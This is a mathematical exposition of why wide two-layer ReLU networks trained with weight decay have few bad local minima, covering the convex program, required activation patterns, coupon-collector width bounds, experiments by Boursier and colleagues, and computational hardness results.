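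On the same data, the program without the inequalities could reach a lower loss than any real network can. The pattern that is active only on (1, 0) could have the vector (0.9, 0), and the program would compute the predictions as 0.9, 0 and 0, with a loss of 0.095. But a ReLU neuron with this product vector is also active on (1, 1), where it outputs 0.9 instead of 0, so its true loss is 0.5, the same as that of the zero network.

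### Why n+1 neurons are enough

The program has 2P vectors, but it always has an optimal solution in which at most n+1 of them are non-zero. Wang and colleagues prove this with Carathéodory's theorem. By this theorem, if a point in n-dimensional space is a weighted average of a collection of points, then it is also a weighted average of at most n+1 of them. The weights in both averages are non-negative and add up to one.

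Suppose a network of any width reaches the minimum of the program, and let R be the sum of the lengths of its product vectors. For each non-zero neuron i, let q_i be the list of n predictions the neuron would make by itself if its product vector v_i were rescaled to length R. The neuron contributes (‖v_i‖/R) q_i to the network's predictions. The fractions ‖v_i‖/R add up to one, so the network's list of predictions is a weighted average of the points q_i.

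By Carathéodory's theorem, at most n+1 of these points are needed, with new weights μ_i. We give each corresponding neuron a product vector of length μ_i R in its old direction and set the other neurons to zero. The predictions stay the same, and so does the penalty, because the new lengths add up to R. The network is therefore still optimal, and it has at most n+1 non-zero neurons.

The theorem follows from counting equations. Suppose a weighted average uses n+2 or more points q_i. The conditions Σ_i c_i q_i = 0 and Σ_i c_i = 0 give n+1 equations in the coefficients c_i, with n from the first condition (one for each data point) and one from the second. There are more unknowns than equations, so there is a solution in which the c_i are not all zero. Adding the same multiple of c_i to the weight of each q_i changes neither the average nor the sum of the weights. We increase the multiple until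 the first weight reaches zero, drop that point, and repeat until n+1 or fewer points remain.

Pilanci and Ergen give the bound as n in one place and n+1 in another, and n is correct for the squared error with positive β. At an optimum, every non-zero neuron satisfies the limit condition from the duality argument, so z·q_i = βR for each of them. If Σ_i c_i q_i = 0, taking the dot product with z gives βR Σ_i c_i = 0. The condition Σ_i c_i = 0 therefore holds automatically, leaving only n equations, so we can remove a neuron whenever there are n+1. The two-point example needs two neurons, so the bound cannot be lower than n in general. The rest of the argument uses n+1, as Boursier and colleagues do, and the extra neuron has little effect on the required widths.

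The n+1 bound is older than the convex program. Zeger and Pilanci trace it to work by Bengio and colleagues on infinitely wide networks with a sparsity penalty on the output weights. They also describe a pruning method that starts from an optimal solution and repeatedly removes a neuron whose predictions are a linear combination of the others'. It ends with an optimal network of the smallest possible width.

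### Required patterns and the smallest optimal network

Any of the remaining n+1 neurons that have the same pattern can be merged. In an optimal network such neurons already point in the same direction, so merging them does not change the loss. Therefore some optimal network has at most n+1 non-zero neurons, no two of which share a pattern.

We choose one such network and call the patterns of its non-zero neurons the required patterns. The two-point example has two, one active on the left and one active on the right, both with positive output weight. The three-point example has one. If there are several optimal networks of this kind, the required patterns depend on which one we choose. If a neuron has w·x_k = 0 at a data point, it lies in the closure of more than one pattern, so we also have to choose one of those patterns. The argument for wide networks works with any choices, as long as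 they stay fixed.

Wang and colleagues write m* for the smallest number of non-zero vectors in any optimal solution of the program. This is also the smallest number of non-zero neurons a network needs to reach the lowest loss possible at any width, so a network narrower than m* cannot reach the program's minimum. The number m* is never more than n+1 and can be much smaller. In the three-point example it is 1. In the two-point example it is 2 at β = 0.1, 1 for β from 1 up to 2, and 0 after that. The global minimum at width one in the two-point example with β = 0.1 is 0.695, which is above the program's minimum.

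A width of m* or even n+1 guarantees only that an optimal network exists, and training may still fail to find it. Pilanci and Ergen fitted five data points on a line, with a bias, using networks of width 8, 15 and 50, all above n+1 = 6. They ran stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from part of the data at each step, ten times at each width. At width 8, runs got stuck above the minimum of the convex program, and the number of successful runs increased with the width.

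### The set of all optimal networks

Wang and colleagues proved that, for any width m of at least m*, one can obtain all global minima by taking each optimal solution of the program with at most m non-zero vectors, converting it to weights, and then splitting and permuting the neurons in every possible way. The resulting networks are all optimal because neither splitting nor permuting changes the loss. Conversely, every optimal network is nearly minimal, so merging its neurons gives an optimal solution of the program, and splitting that solution again recovers the original network.

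The program can have more than one optimal solution, but with the squared error all of them make the same predictions on the data. If two solutions made different predictions, the point halfway between them would have an error strictly smaller than their average error and a penalty no larger than their average penalty, so its objective value would be below the minimum, which is impossible. Since all global minima have the same error, they also have the same total penalty. Two optimal networks can still give different outputs on inputs outside the data.

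For one-dimensional inputs, Eshima and Yamada calculated the dimension of the set of global minima. If the optimum needs neurons on both sides of zero, the dimension is m − 2 for a sufficiently large width m. Each neuron is balanced and so has one free number, and the total length on each side is fixed, which removes two degrees of freedom. At width three the dimension is one, which matches the closed loop of global minima in the two-point example. Without weight decay, each neuron has two free numbers and the dimension is 2m − 2. A network of width 100 has 200 parameters, and its set of global minima has dimension 98 with weight decay and 198 without it.

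## Why a region with the required patterns has no bad minimum

An activation region gives each of the m neurons a pattern. Lemma 1 of Boursier and colleagues concerns regions that give every required pattern to at least one neuron. It asserts that the closure of such a region contains a global minimum, and that every regional minimum in the closure is global. The proof has six premises:

1. Some optimal network has at most n+1 non-zero neurons, no two of them with the same pattern. Their patterns are the required patterns.
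2. The region gives each required pattern to at least one neuron.
3. Reordering the neurons does not change the loss.
4. Setting any neurons to zero keeps a network in the closure of its region.
5. At a regional minimum, every neuron is balanced.
6. Within the closure, the loss of a balanced network is a convex function of its product vectors, and the allowed product vectors form a convex set.

With weight decay and a convex error, only premise 2 depends on the region.

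### A global minimum in the closure

We start with the optimal network from premise 1. For each of its non-zero neurons, the region has a position with the same pattern, so we can move the neuron there. Each neuron gets its own position because their patterns differ. We set the neurons in all other positions to zero. The loss is still the lowest possible, since we have only reordered the neurons.

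The zero neurons fit whatever patterns the region assigns to them, because the zero neuron lies in the closure of every pattern. Multiplying a neuron's input and output weights by a positive number t doesn't change its pattern, and the neuron approaches the zero neuron as t goes to zero.

In the two-point example, one region of width-four networks has a first neuron that is active on the right with a negative output weight, a second that is active on the left with a positive output weight, and a third and fourth that are active on the right with positive output weights. We put the left neuron, with product vector −0.9, in the second position and the right neuron, with product vector 1.9, in the third, and set the other two neurons to zero. This network has the minimal loss of 0.29 and lies in the closure of the region.

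Boursier and colleagues require a matching position for all n+1 neurons of the optimal network, but only the non-zero neurons need one.

### Every regional minimum is global

The straight-line argument from the previous section now applies, with a global minimum as the target. Suppose θ is a regional minimum in the closure, with loss L(θ) above the global minimum L*. Let v_i be its product vectors, and let v*_i be those of the global minimum that we have just placed in the same closure. Join the two by a straight line:

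v_i(t) = (1 − t)v_i + t v*_i, for t from 0 to 1

Both ends satisfy the pattern inequalities of the region, so every point on the line does too. By convexity, the objective at v(t) is at most

(1 − t)L(θ) + tL* = L(θ) − t(L(θ) − L*)

which is below L(θ) for every positive t, however small.

To complete the proof, we convert the line back into weights with the formula from the previous section, w_i(t) = v_i(t)/√‖v_i(t)‖ and a_i(t) = s_i √‖v_i(t)‖, where s_i is the sign of neuron i's output weight in the region. The loss of this network equals the convex objective, and at t = 0 the network is θ itself, because θ is balanced. The weights change continuously, even where v_i(t) = 0 and the formula would divide by zero, because ‖w_i(t)‖ and |a_i(t)| both equal √‖v_i(t)‖ and so shrink to zero there. The closure therefore contains networks arbitrarily close to θ with lower loss, so θ is not a regional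 minimum.

We can follow the path in a region of width three with two right positive neurons and one left positive neuron. Start with product vectors 0.95, 0.95 and 0, which give a loss of 0.695, and move towards 1.9, 0 and −0.9. The two right neurons always add up to 1.9, while the left neuron grows from zero, and the loss is

0.695 − 0.81t + 0.405t²

At t = 0.01 the loss has fallen by about 0.008, and the left neuron has input weight −0.095 and output weight 0.095. The weights grow in proportion to √t, so the loss falls in proportion to the square of the distance moved. The starting point therefore has zero gradient but is not a minimum.

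The sign s_i has to come from the region, not from the starting network. In their proof, Boursier and colleagues use sign(a_i), where a_i is the output weight at θ. If the neuron is zero at θ, then sign(a_i) = 0, and the formula would keep the output weight at zero while the neuron should be growing. Taking s_i from the region's pattern repairs the proof, but always choosing +1 does not. If the label at x = 1 were −2 and a zero neuron had the pattern right negative, the neuron would have to grow with a negative output weight, because a positive one would move the prediction away from the label and raise the loss.

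### Regions are either good or bad throughout

The second half of the proof uses the required patterns only to guarantee that the region's closure contains a global minimum. Any region whose closure contains a global minimum therefore has no bad regional minimum. If the closure contains no global minimum, all of the region's regional minima are bad.

The required patterns are sufficient for a region to be good but not always necessary, because they come from one chosen optimal network and there may be others. For example, with the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all with label 1, and β = 0.1, one optimal network has neurons with product vectors (0.929, 0.929) and (−0.929, −0.929), and another has (0.929, −0.929) and (−0.929, 0.929). All the output weights are positive. Both networks predict 0.929 at every point and have a loss of 0.273, and the lower bound from the errors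 in the previous section shows that no network has a lower loss. If we choose the first network, a width-two region with the second network's patterns has neither required pattern, but its closure contains a global minimum.

The lemma rules out bad regional minima, and every local minimum is also a regional minimum, so a bad local minimum cannot lie in the closure of any good region. At width two in the two-point example, the network with product vectors 1.9 and 0 lies in the closures of four regions, because the zero neuron fits every pattern. One of the four also contains a global minimum, so this network cannot be a local minimum. The network with product vectors 0.95 and 0.95 is a bad local minimum. It lies in the closure of only one region, which lacks the left pattern.

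### What each premise contributes

One neuron per required pattern is enough because of *merging*. Without it, an optimal network made of five pieces of one neuron, as in the three-point example, would seem to require a region with five neurons of that pattern. Carathéodory's theorem limits the number of required patterns to n+1. The lemma doesn't use this limit, but the limit affects the width at which most regions have all the required patterns.

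Because neurons can be *permuted*, the required patterns can appear in any positions. In the two-point example, the share of regions that qualify therefore approaches one as the width grows. If the left neuron had to come first and the right neuron second, the share would be one in sixteen at every width.

We can set the remaining neurons to zero and ignore them, but only because the lemma is about the closures of regions. For example, suppose a region of width three has a left positive, a right positive and a right negative neuron. The third neuron cannot be zero inside the region, so the loss there can get arbitrarily close to its minimum of 0.29 but reaches it only on the boundary.

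*Rescaling* connects the path to its starting point, θ. If θ had an unbalanced neuron, the path would begin with a jump to the balanced version of θ. This case doesn't matter because an unbalanced network is never a regional minimum.

The loss is convex in the product vectors but not in the weights, so it can rise along a straight line in the weights. For example, suppose two right positive neurons, one with product vector 1.9 and the other with zero, exchange places. Along a straight line in the product vectors, the total stays at 1.9 and the loss on the right-hand point stays at 0.195. At the midpoint of a straight line in the weights, each neuron has half the weights of the original nonzero neuron, and so a quarter of its product vector. The prediction falls to 0.95 and the loss rises to about 0.646.

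### The restricted convex program

If a region lacks a required pattern, the convex program still determines how bad the region's minima are. The restricted program, usually called the subsampled convex program, keeps only some of the full program's patterns and fixes the vectors of the others at zero. Its minimum cannot be lower than the full program's, because the full program allows every choice that the restricted one does. Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022) proved in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that the two minima are equal if the kept patterns include those of an optimal network.

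The program restricted to one region's patterns is equivalent to the regional problem, because extra neurons with the same pattern never lower the minimum loss. The excess loss of a regional minimum is therefore the restricted program's minimum minus the full program's minimum. In the two-point example, the full program's minimum is 0.29. The excess loss is 0.405 in a region without the left positive pattern, 1.805 in one without the right positive pattern, and 2.21 in one without either. These values do not depend on the width.

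Wang and colleagues state in their Theorem 3 that every Clarke stationary point of the full loss, and so every local minimum, solves a restricted version of the program. The restricted program includes only the lists of active points that the non-zero neurons at that point use, and it allows both signs of the output weight for each list. Ergen and Pilanci state a version of this theorem for other activations made of two straight pieces.

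When no data point lies on the boundary of a non-zero neuron, the proof is short. Let z_k = y_k − ŷ_k be the errors of the stationary network. For each list S that it uses, let G be the sum of z_k x_k over the points in S. The gradient condition for a balanced neuron, w = (a/β)G, implies that G has length exactly β. Now take any other vectors v'_j for the same lists, with predictions ŷ'_k. Each vector contributes ±G_j·v'_j to the sum Σ_k z_k ŷ'_k, so

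Σ_k z_k ŷ'_k ≤ β Σ_j ‖v'_j‖

The two sides are equal for the network's own vectors. The squared error is convex, so changing the predictions from ŷ to ŷ' lowers it by at most Σ_k z_k(ŷ'_k − ŷ_k). By the inequality, this is at most the increase in the penalty. So no other choice of vectors for these lists gives a lower total of squared error and penalty.

In the two-point example, the restricted program for a stationary network with neurons only on the right has two unknowns, r₊ and r₋, and its solution is r₊ = 1.9 and r₋ = 0. The network with one neuron of size 1.9 and the network with two neurons of size 0.95 both correspond to this solution. The theorem therefore gives both networks an excess loss of 0.405 and does not distinguish the saddle from the bad local minimum.

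The theorem also implies that, at any width, the loss can take only finitely many values at stationary points, because there are finitely many sets of lists and each has one minimum. In the two-point example, these values are the four losses in the previous section's table.

### Stationary points on a boundary

If a data point lies on a neuron's boundary, the restricted program needs patterns that can mark a point as active, inactive or exactly on the boundary. Take the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1, and β = 0.1. A single neuron with product vector (0.9, 0) and positive output weight predicts 0.9 and 0, with a loss of 0.595. The second point is on its boundary. The network is Clarke stationary, because the gradient is zero if we count the neuron as inactive on that point. But turning the neuron slightly towards the second point lowers the loss. Among neurons active on both points,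 the best has product vector (0.929, 0.929) and a loss of 0.136. Wang and colleagues' theorem remains true because their restricted program keeps the second point on the neuron's boundary, and (0.9, 0) is the best vector under that constraint.

The reverse of Theorem 3 can also fail on a boundary, where a solution of a restricted program need not be a stationary point. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) cites the theorem as an equivalence, but the three-point example, with labels 1, 0 and 0 on the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), is a counterexample. If the program allows only one neuron, active on (1, 0) alone and with positive output weight, the best product vector is about (0.859, −0.859), with a loss of 0.131, and the point (1, 1) lies on its boundary. The gradient with respect to the input weights is about (−0.078, −0.078), so gradient descent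 does not stop at this bad regional minimum but crosses the boundary towards the global minimum at (0.86, −0.79), where the loss is 0.129.

Boursier and colleagues therefore test bad regional minima separately in their experiments. They sample activation regions, keep one neuron per pattern, and solve the regional problem with a convex solver. A region counts as containing a global minimum if its best loss is within 10⁻⁷ of the minimum of the full program. Otherwise they check whether the regional minimum is stationary for the full loss. Where a data point lies on a boundary, they choose the ReLU slope between 0 and 1 that makes the gradient smallest. The minimum at (0.859, −0.859) would fail this test, but the network with one right neuron and one zero neuron, which is a saddle, would pass. Their reported proportions of bad minima may therefore include some saddles.

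### How large the gap is

The gap can shrink during training because neurons change their patterns. ICLR Blogposts trained 20 neurons on 100 points in 10 dimensions, with labels that depend linearly on the inputs, and at every step solved the program restricted to the network's current patterns. At the start, the loss was 1 and the restricted minimum was 0.1. By about step 175, gradient descent had gone below 0.1, which it could not have done if the neurons had kept their initial patterns. After 300 steps, the 20 neurons had only five different patterns.

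*Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a guarantee for a convex relaxation that uses only max(m*, O(log n)) randomly sampled patterns, where O(log n) grows no faster than a multiple of log n. The paper also proves that many stationary points have a loss within a logarithmic factor of the global minimum, under an assumption about how training from a random start treats the patterns. A network can therefore miss some required patterns and still come fairly close to the best loss, although a logarithmic factor is a loose guarantee for any particular data set.

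## How many neurons are enough

By Lemma 1, a region is good if each required pattern belongs to at least one neuron. The closure of such a region contains a global minimum and no bad regional minimum. A wider network has more neurons to cover the required patterns, so a larger share of its regions are good. The required width depends mainly on how many patterns a neuron can have.

### Counting the patterns

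Each data point x_k defines a hyperplane w·x_k = 0 in the space of input weights (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The n hyperplanes cut this space into cones, one for each possible list of active points. Let P(n, d) be the number of cones.

To find P(n, d), add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last one splits every cone that it passes through and leaves the others whole. It passes through as many cones as the other n − 1 hyperplanes cut out within it, and it has only d − 1 dimensions. Therefore

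P(n, d) = P(n − 1, d) + P(n − 1, d − 1)

with P(1, d) = P(n, 1) = 2. The solution is Cover's formula, published by Thomas Cover in 1965:

P(n, d) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(n − 1, i)

Here C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n − 1. The formula holds for data in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of the points are linearly independent. Since the output weight can have either sign, a neuron has

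q = 4 Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(n − 1, i)

possible patterns. This gives 4 in the two-point example and 12 in the three-point example, as before.

The count is largest when the data are in general position, as Karhadkar and colleagues point out, so the formula is an upper bound for other data. For example, the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) from the previous section have only two distinct boundary lines, so they allow four lists of active points, while the formula gives eight.

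If the dimension d is at least n, every list can occur and q = 2^(n+1). At n = 2d, exactly half of all lists can occur. For fixed d and growing n, the last term of the sum dominates, so q grows like n^(d−1). Boursier and colleagues use the simpler bound that q is at most a constant times min(n^d, 2^n). This bound can be loose. For example, at n = 16 and d = 2, q is 64 and n^d is 256.

### Drawing patterns at random

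Each neuron can have any of the q patterns independently of the others, so a network of width m has q^m regions. Picking a region uniformly at random is the same as drawing m patterns independently and uniformly. Finding how many neurons are enough is then a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons one must draw to obtain a given set. Here the coupons are the q patterns, and at most n + 1 of them are needed.

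A particular pattern is missing after m draws with probability (1 − 1/q)^m, which is at most e^(−m/q). The probability that at least one of n + 1 required patterns is missing is therefore at most (n + 1)e^(−m/q). This is no larger than ε if

m ≥ q ln((n + 1)/ε)

At this width, at most a share ε of the regions lack a required pattern.

In the two-point example we can compute the share exactly. A region is good if it has a left positive and a right positive neuron. Each is missing with probability (3/4)^m, and both are missing with probability (1/2)^m, so the share of good regions is

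1 − 2(3/4)^m + (1/2)^m

The share of good regions is 12.5% at width 2 (2 out of 16), 88.8% at width 10 and 99.4% at width 20. It first exceeds 95% at width 13. The general bound with n + 1 = 3 gives a width of 17, which is fairly close.

Bad regions become a smaller fraction of all regions as width increases, but their number still grows. There are about 117,000 bad regions at width 10 and about 7 billion, out of 1.1 trillion regions, at width 20.

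For data in general position and ε = 0.05, the bound gives these widths:

| Data points n | Dimension d | Patterns q | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 74 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 148 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 148 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 167 |
| 8 | 4 | 256 | 1,330 |
| 8 | 8 | 512 | 2,659 |
| 16 | 2 | 64 | 374 |
| 16 | 4 | 2,304 | 13,430 |
| 16 | 8 | 65,536 | 382,006 |

Nearly all of the growth in width comes from q, because ε and the number of required patterns appear only inside the logarithm. At n = 16 and d = 2, lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the width from 374 to 624, while requiring one pattern instead of 17 lowers it to 192. Carathéodory's theorem, which limits the required patterns to n + 1, therefore reduces the width only modestly. In the last row, a region with all 65,536 patterns would need about 923,000 neurons, 2.4 times as many as in the table.

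The required width soon becomes very large. The network in the ICLR Blogposts article had 20 neurons and was trained on 100 data points in 10 dimensions. For data of that size, q is about 7.7 trillion and the bound is about 58 trillion neurons. Boursier and colleagues themselves call the required width unrealistic in practice because it would take too much computation.

In low dimensions the bound is moderate. With one-dimensional inputs and a bias, d is 2 and q is 4n. For the five points on a line that Pilanci and Ergen fitted, q is 20 and the bound is 96 neurons. Their networks had 8, 15 and 50 neurons. The probability that a random region has any given pattern is 34%, 54% and 92% at these widths, which fits their finding that more runs succeeded as the width grew.

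### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Boursier and colleagues combines the coupon argument with Lemma 1. In the notation used here, it reads as follows. Let ε be a number between 0 and 1. If m = Ω(min(n^d, 2^n) log(n/ε)), then for any λ > 0, all except at most a share ε of the non-empty activation regions have both of these properties:

1. The closure of the region contains a global minimum of the loss with weight decay.
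2. The closure contains no bad local minimum of that loss restricted to the closure.

Ω means that m is at least some constant times the expression in brackets. The theorem does not include the constant's value, but its proof gives the explicit condition m ≥ q ln((n + 1)/ε). A bad local minimum of the restricted loss is the same as a bad regional minimum in the earlier sections, and β = nλ. The theorem also covers the limit of vanishing weight decay, where the aim is to find the smallest weights that fit the data exactly.

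The sufficient width does not depend on the labels or on λ, but which regions are exceptional can depend on both, because the required patterns do. In the two-point example with β between 1 and 2, the best network has only a right neuron, so the share of good regions is 1 − (3/4)^m. At width 10, this share is 94.4%, compared with 88.8% at β = 0.1.

Boursier and colleagues count a neuron as active on x_k when w·x_k is zero or positive, so a neuron with w = 0 is active on every point. If "non-empty" is taken literally, the two-point example then has an additional list, active on both points, that only w = 0 satisfies. The proof uses Cover's formula, which leaves out such degenerate cases, so the theorem should be read as leaving them out too.

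The first version of *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) summarized this result by describing the landscape as "free of spurious local minima". The published version describes bad minima as a negligible fraction of all local minima, which is closer to the theorem but still not the same, since the theorem counts regions rather than minima.

### Experiments on Gaussian data

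Boursier and colleagues tested the prediction on the nine combinations of n and d in the table. They drew the data points from a standard Gaussian and took the labels from a fixed "teacher" ReLU network with 10 neurons. They set λ = 0.01, so β was 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 for the three values of n. For each width, from about 100 to about 100,000, they sampled 100 regions uniformly at random and solved the convex problem in each. They repeated this for five data sets.

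The share of regions with a global minimum was small at widths below q and approached 1 once the width exceeded q. The coupon argument predicts a rise like this. If r patterns are required and q is large, the share of regions with all of them is about (1 − e^(−m/q))^r. With r = 5, this is 10% at m = q, 48% at m = 2q and 97% at m = 5q, but almost zero at a tenth of q. For n = 16 and d = 8, the largest width tested was about 1.5 times q, well short of the 382,000 neurons in the table. Even where all 100 sampled regions are good, the true share of bad ones could be up to about 3%.

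The share of regions with a bad minimum was close to zero at widths above q, as the theorem predicts, and reached only about 10% at lower widths. Most regions at those lower widths therefore had neither a global minimum nor a bad minimum that passed the stationarity test. In such a region the best point lies on the boundary, and the negative gradient of the full loss points out of the region, so gradient descent would move to another region. Boursier and colleagues infer from the 10% that training is fairly likely to end in a bad minimum at these widths. That inference is uncertain, because the share of regions with a bad minimum is not the probability that training ends in one, and some of the points counted as bad minima may be saddles.

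They also tried labels drawn at random from the interval between −1 and 1, and data in much higher dimensions, and in both cases the curves turned at the same place. With many more data points, however, the share of regions with bad minima fell towards zero even at widths far below q. They suspect this happened because a small teacher generated the labels without noise. With such labels, they believe, the landscape should become favourable at a width close to the teacher's number of parameters, which is 50 for 10 neurons in four dimensions. They have not proved this.

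### Regions of unequal size

The theorem treats all regions equally, regardless of size. But networks usually start from random Gaussian weights, which land in wide cones more often than in narrow ones. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that a version of the theorem that accounted for size would describe practice better, but they leave it open because the analysis would be much harder.

In the three-point example, the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) divide the plane of input weights into six cones, two with an angle of 90 degrees and four with an angle of 45 degrees. The one required pattern is active on (1, 0) and (1, 1) and has a positive output weight. Its cone is 45 degrees wide, so a Gaussian neuron has this pattern with probability 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. In a uniform draw from the 12 patterns (six cones, two output signs), the probability is 1/12. For 95% of networks to have the pattern,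 the width must be at least 35 with uniform draws and 47 with Gaussian weights.

The coupon argument still works with unequal probabilities, but the sufficient width then depends on the probability of the rarest required pattern. If a random neuron has each required pattern with probability at least δ, a width of (1/δ) ln((n + 1)/ε) is enough, by a lemma of Karhadkar and colleagues.

That pattern can be very rare when two data points are nearly parallel, although the count q does not depend on how close they are. For two points of length 1, Karhadkar and colleagues calculate that a Gaussian neuron is active on exactly one of them with probability arccos(x_j·x_k)/π, which is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. If the angle is one degree and every optimal network needs a positive neuron that is active on x_j and strictly inactive on x_k, a random neuron has this pattern with probability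 at most 1/720. A network then needs more than 2,100 neurons to contain such a neuron with probability 95%.

Training can also be easier when the required patterns have wide cones. Boursier and colleagues repeated their experiment using Gaussian weights to choose the regions, and the curves looked similar to those for uniformly drawn regions. For some kinds of data, the landscape seemed favourable at somewhat smaller widths. These runs did not test the unfavourable case of nearly parallel data points, because such points are rare in Gaussian data.

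For networks without weight decay, Karhadkar and colleagues proved that if the data points are sufficiently separated, regions with bad minima take up little of the parameter space at widths of order n/d, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the separation. No comparable theorem exists for networks with weight decay.

### What a narrower network loses

Below the width in Theorem 1, most regions may lack a required pattern. For random data, *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* bounds how much higher the loss can then be. The theorem assumes that the entries of the data points are independent standard Gaussian numbers, that the ratio c = n/d is a constant of at least 1, and that d is large enough. It considers the convex program restricted to m/2 lists of active points, sampled with Gaussian weights. Each list can have output weights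 of both signs. If m is at least the larger of m* (the number of neurons in the smallest optimal network) and

320(√c + 1)² log(n/δ)

then, with high probability, the restricted program's minimum is at most C√(log 2n) times the lowest loss of any network, for some constant C. Here δ controls the probability that the bound fails.

For n = d = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the expression gives about 12,700 neurons, assuming this d is large enough for the theorem. There are q = 2^1001 patterns, more than 10^301. For random data, a tiny sample of the patterns is therefore enough for a guarantee, though a weaker one than a guarantee of a global minimum.

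The proof first drops the pattern inequalities, so that each sampled list can have any vector. A number of lists proportional to log n then gives a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, because the average effect of the sampled lists is close to the average over all random lists. The second step restores the inequalities by writing each vector as the difference of two vectors that satisfy them, one for a neuron with positive output weight and one for a neuron with negative output weight. The two vectors are longer in total than the original, which raises the penalty. In a narrow cone they can be much longer, but for Gaussian data the lengthening is at most of order √(log n), which gives the factor in the theorem.

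The constant C is large. At n = d = 1,000, the factors in the two steps multiply to about 7,000. Even the zero network, which predicts zero everywhere, satisfies a bound this loose unless the lowest possible loss is less than 1/7,000 of ½ Σ_k y_k². The guarantee is therefore weak at moderate weight decay. It is more useful when β is small, because the lowest loss goes to zero with β, and the bound then implies that the restricted minimum does too.

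In practice the gap seems to be far smaller. In an experiment with 300 data points in 10 dimensions, where q is about 2 × 10^17, the paper reports that about 30 sampled patterns were enough to bring the objective close to its best value.

The paper's bound on stationary points from the previous section has the same factor of order √(log n). It requires that fewer than half of the neurons, chosen at random, change their patterns during training. This condition held in the paper's experiments with gradient descent on random data and on images of handwritten digits. It fails in the ICLR Blogposts run, where 20 neurons ended with five different patterns. If they all started with different patterns, at most five can have kept theirs. The guarantee doesn't cover such narrow networks, even when they train well.

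### The cost of finding the optimum

For some losses, there is a limit to how far a better training method can reduce the enormous width needed, assuming P ≠ NP. This standard but unproved assumption says that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Under it, Wang and Pilanci (2023) proved in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* that, for these losses, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a network whose objective, including weight decay, is within about 0.6% of the minimum.

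The difficulty lies in the condition that certifies a global minimum, |Σ_k z_k max(0, u·x_k)| ≤ β for every unit vector u. If all the z_k are positive, the maximum of the left side over u is the largest length of Σ_{k∈S} z_k x_k over all subsets S of the data. Finding the subset that gives this length is closely related to Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

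Wang and Pilanci's theorem covers the hinge loss, a common loss for classification, and the related problem of separating two classes with the smallest possible weights. It extends to other losses only under a condition that the squared error does not satisfy, so it does not directly apply to the loss studied here. For the hinge loss, it implies that no polynomial number of neurons and steps is enough for gradient descent to reach a near-optimal network on every data set, unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms. This is a worst-case result, so it does not contradict the √(log n) bound for Gaussian data. Wang and Pilanci also show that a polynomial-time algorithm finds the exact optimum if points with the same label never have a negative dot product and points with different labels never have a positive one.

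Other hardness results for ReLU training assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. For example, Froese and Hertrich (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, used it to show that known brute-force methods for training two-layer networks are essentially optimal. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that even counts the solutions in less than exponential time. Whether brute-force training is essentially optimal is now open again. The refutation does not automatically give a faster training method, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are not practical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on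 any input that fits in a computer's memory. Wang and Pilanci's theorem is unaffected because it relies only on P ≠ NP.

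## Orthogonal inputs, where exponential width is needed

The widths in the previous section are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary. Boursier and colleagues test whether such large widths are needed when the inputs are pairwise orthogonal, meaning that x_j·x_k = 0 for any two different points. Their Theorem 3 shows that on such data most regions lack a global minimum unless the width is exponential in n, and that gradient flow fails to reach one at smaller widths.

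Non-zero points can be pairwise orthogonal only if n is at most d. To keep the formulas short, we assume every point has length 1 and no label is zero.

### The best network

Adding a multiple of x_k to a neuron's product vector p changes p·x_k but not p's dot product with any other input. If p·x_k is negative, the neuron outputs zero at x_k, and raising p·x_k to zero shortens p without changing that output. So in an optimal network, any input where a neuron is inactive lies on that neuron's boundary.

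In general, two neurons can be merged only if they have the same pattern. Here, all neurons with positive output weight have non-negative dot products with every data point, so a single neuron whose product vector is the sum of theirs makes the same predictions. By the triangle inequality, its penalty is lower unless the original vectors all point in the same direction. One neuron with positive output weight and one with negative output weight are therefore enough.

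The neuron with positive output weight fits the positively labelled points, and the other neuron fits the rest. If both were active on the same point, lowering both dot products by the same amount would shorten both vectors without changing the prediction.

Let Y₊ be the square root of the sum of the squared positive labels. If the first neuron has a product vector of length r, its best outputs are proportional to the labels, and the cost of the positive class is

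½(Y₊ − r)² + βr

The minimum is at r = Y₊ − β, where the cost is βY₊ − β²/2. The product vector is

p₊ = (1 − β/Y₊) Σ y_k x_k, summed over the points with positive labels

If β is at least Y₊, the neuron is zero. The solution for the negative class has the same form, with that class's labels. Ergen and Pilanci derive the same solution from convex duality in *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2020).

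Suppose 20 points have label 1 and β = 0.1. The regularized loss is 0.442 if one neuron fits all of them and 1.9 if 20 neurons fit one point each. To output 1 at every point, a shared product vector needs length √20 ≈ 4.5, but separate vectors need a total length of 20.

### How few regions qualify

In every optimal network, each non-zero neuron with positive output weight is active on all the positively labelled points. A region's closure can therefore contain a global minimum only if one of its neurons has positive output weight and is active on that whole class. It also needs a neuron with negative output weight that is active on all the negatively labelled points. What these two neurons do on the opposite class doesn't matter, because those points lie on the boundary. Any region with both neurons has a global minimum in its closure. (The displayed formula in Lemma 6 of Boursier and colleagues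 swaps the two classes, but the explanation below it has them the right way round.)

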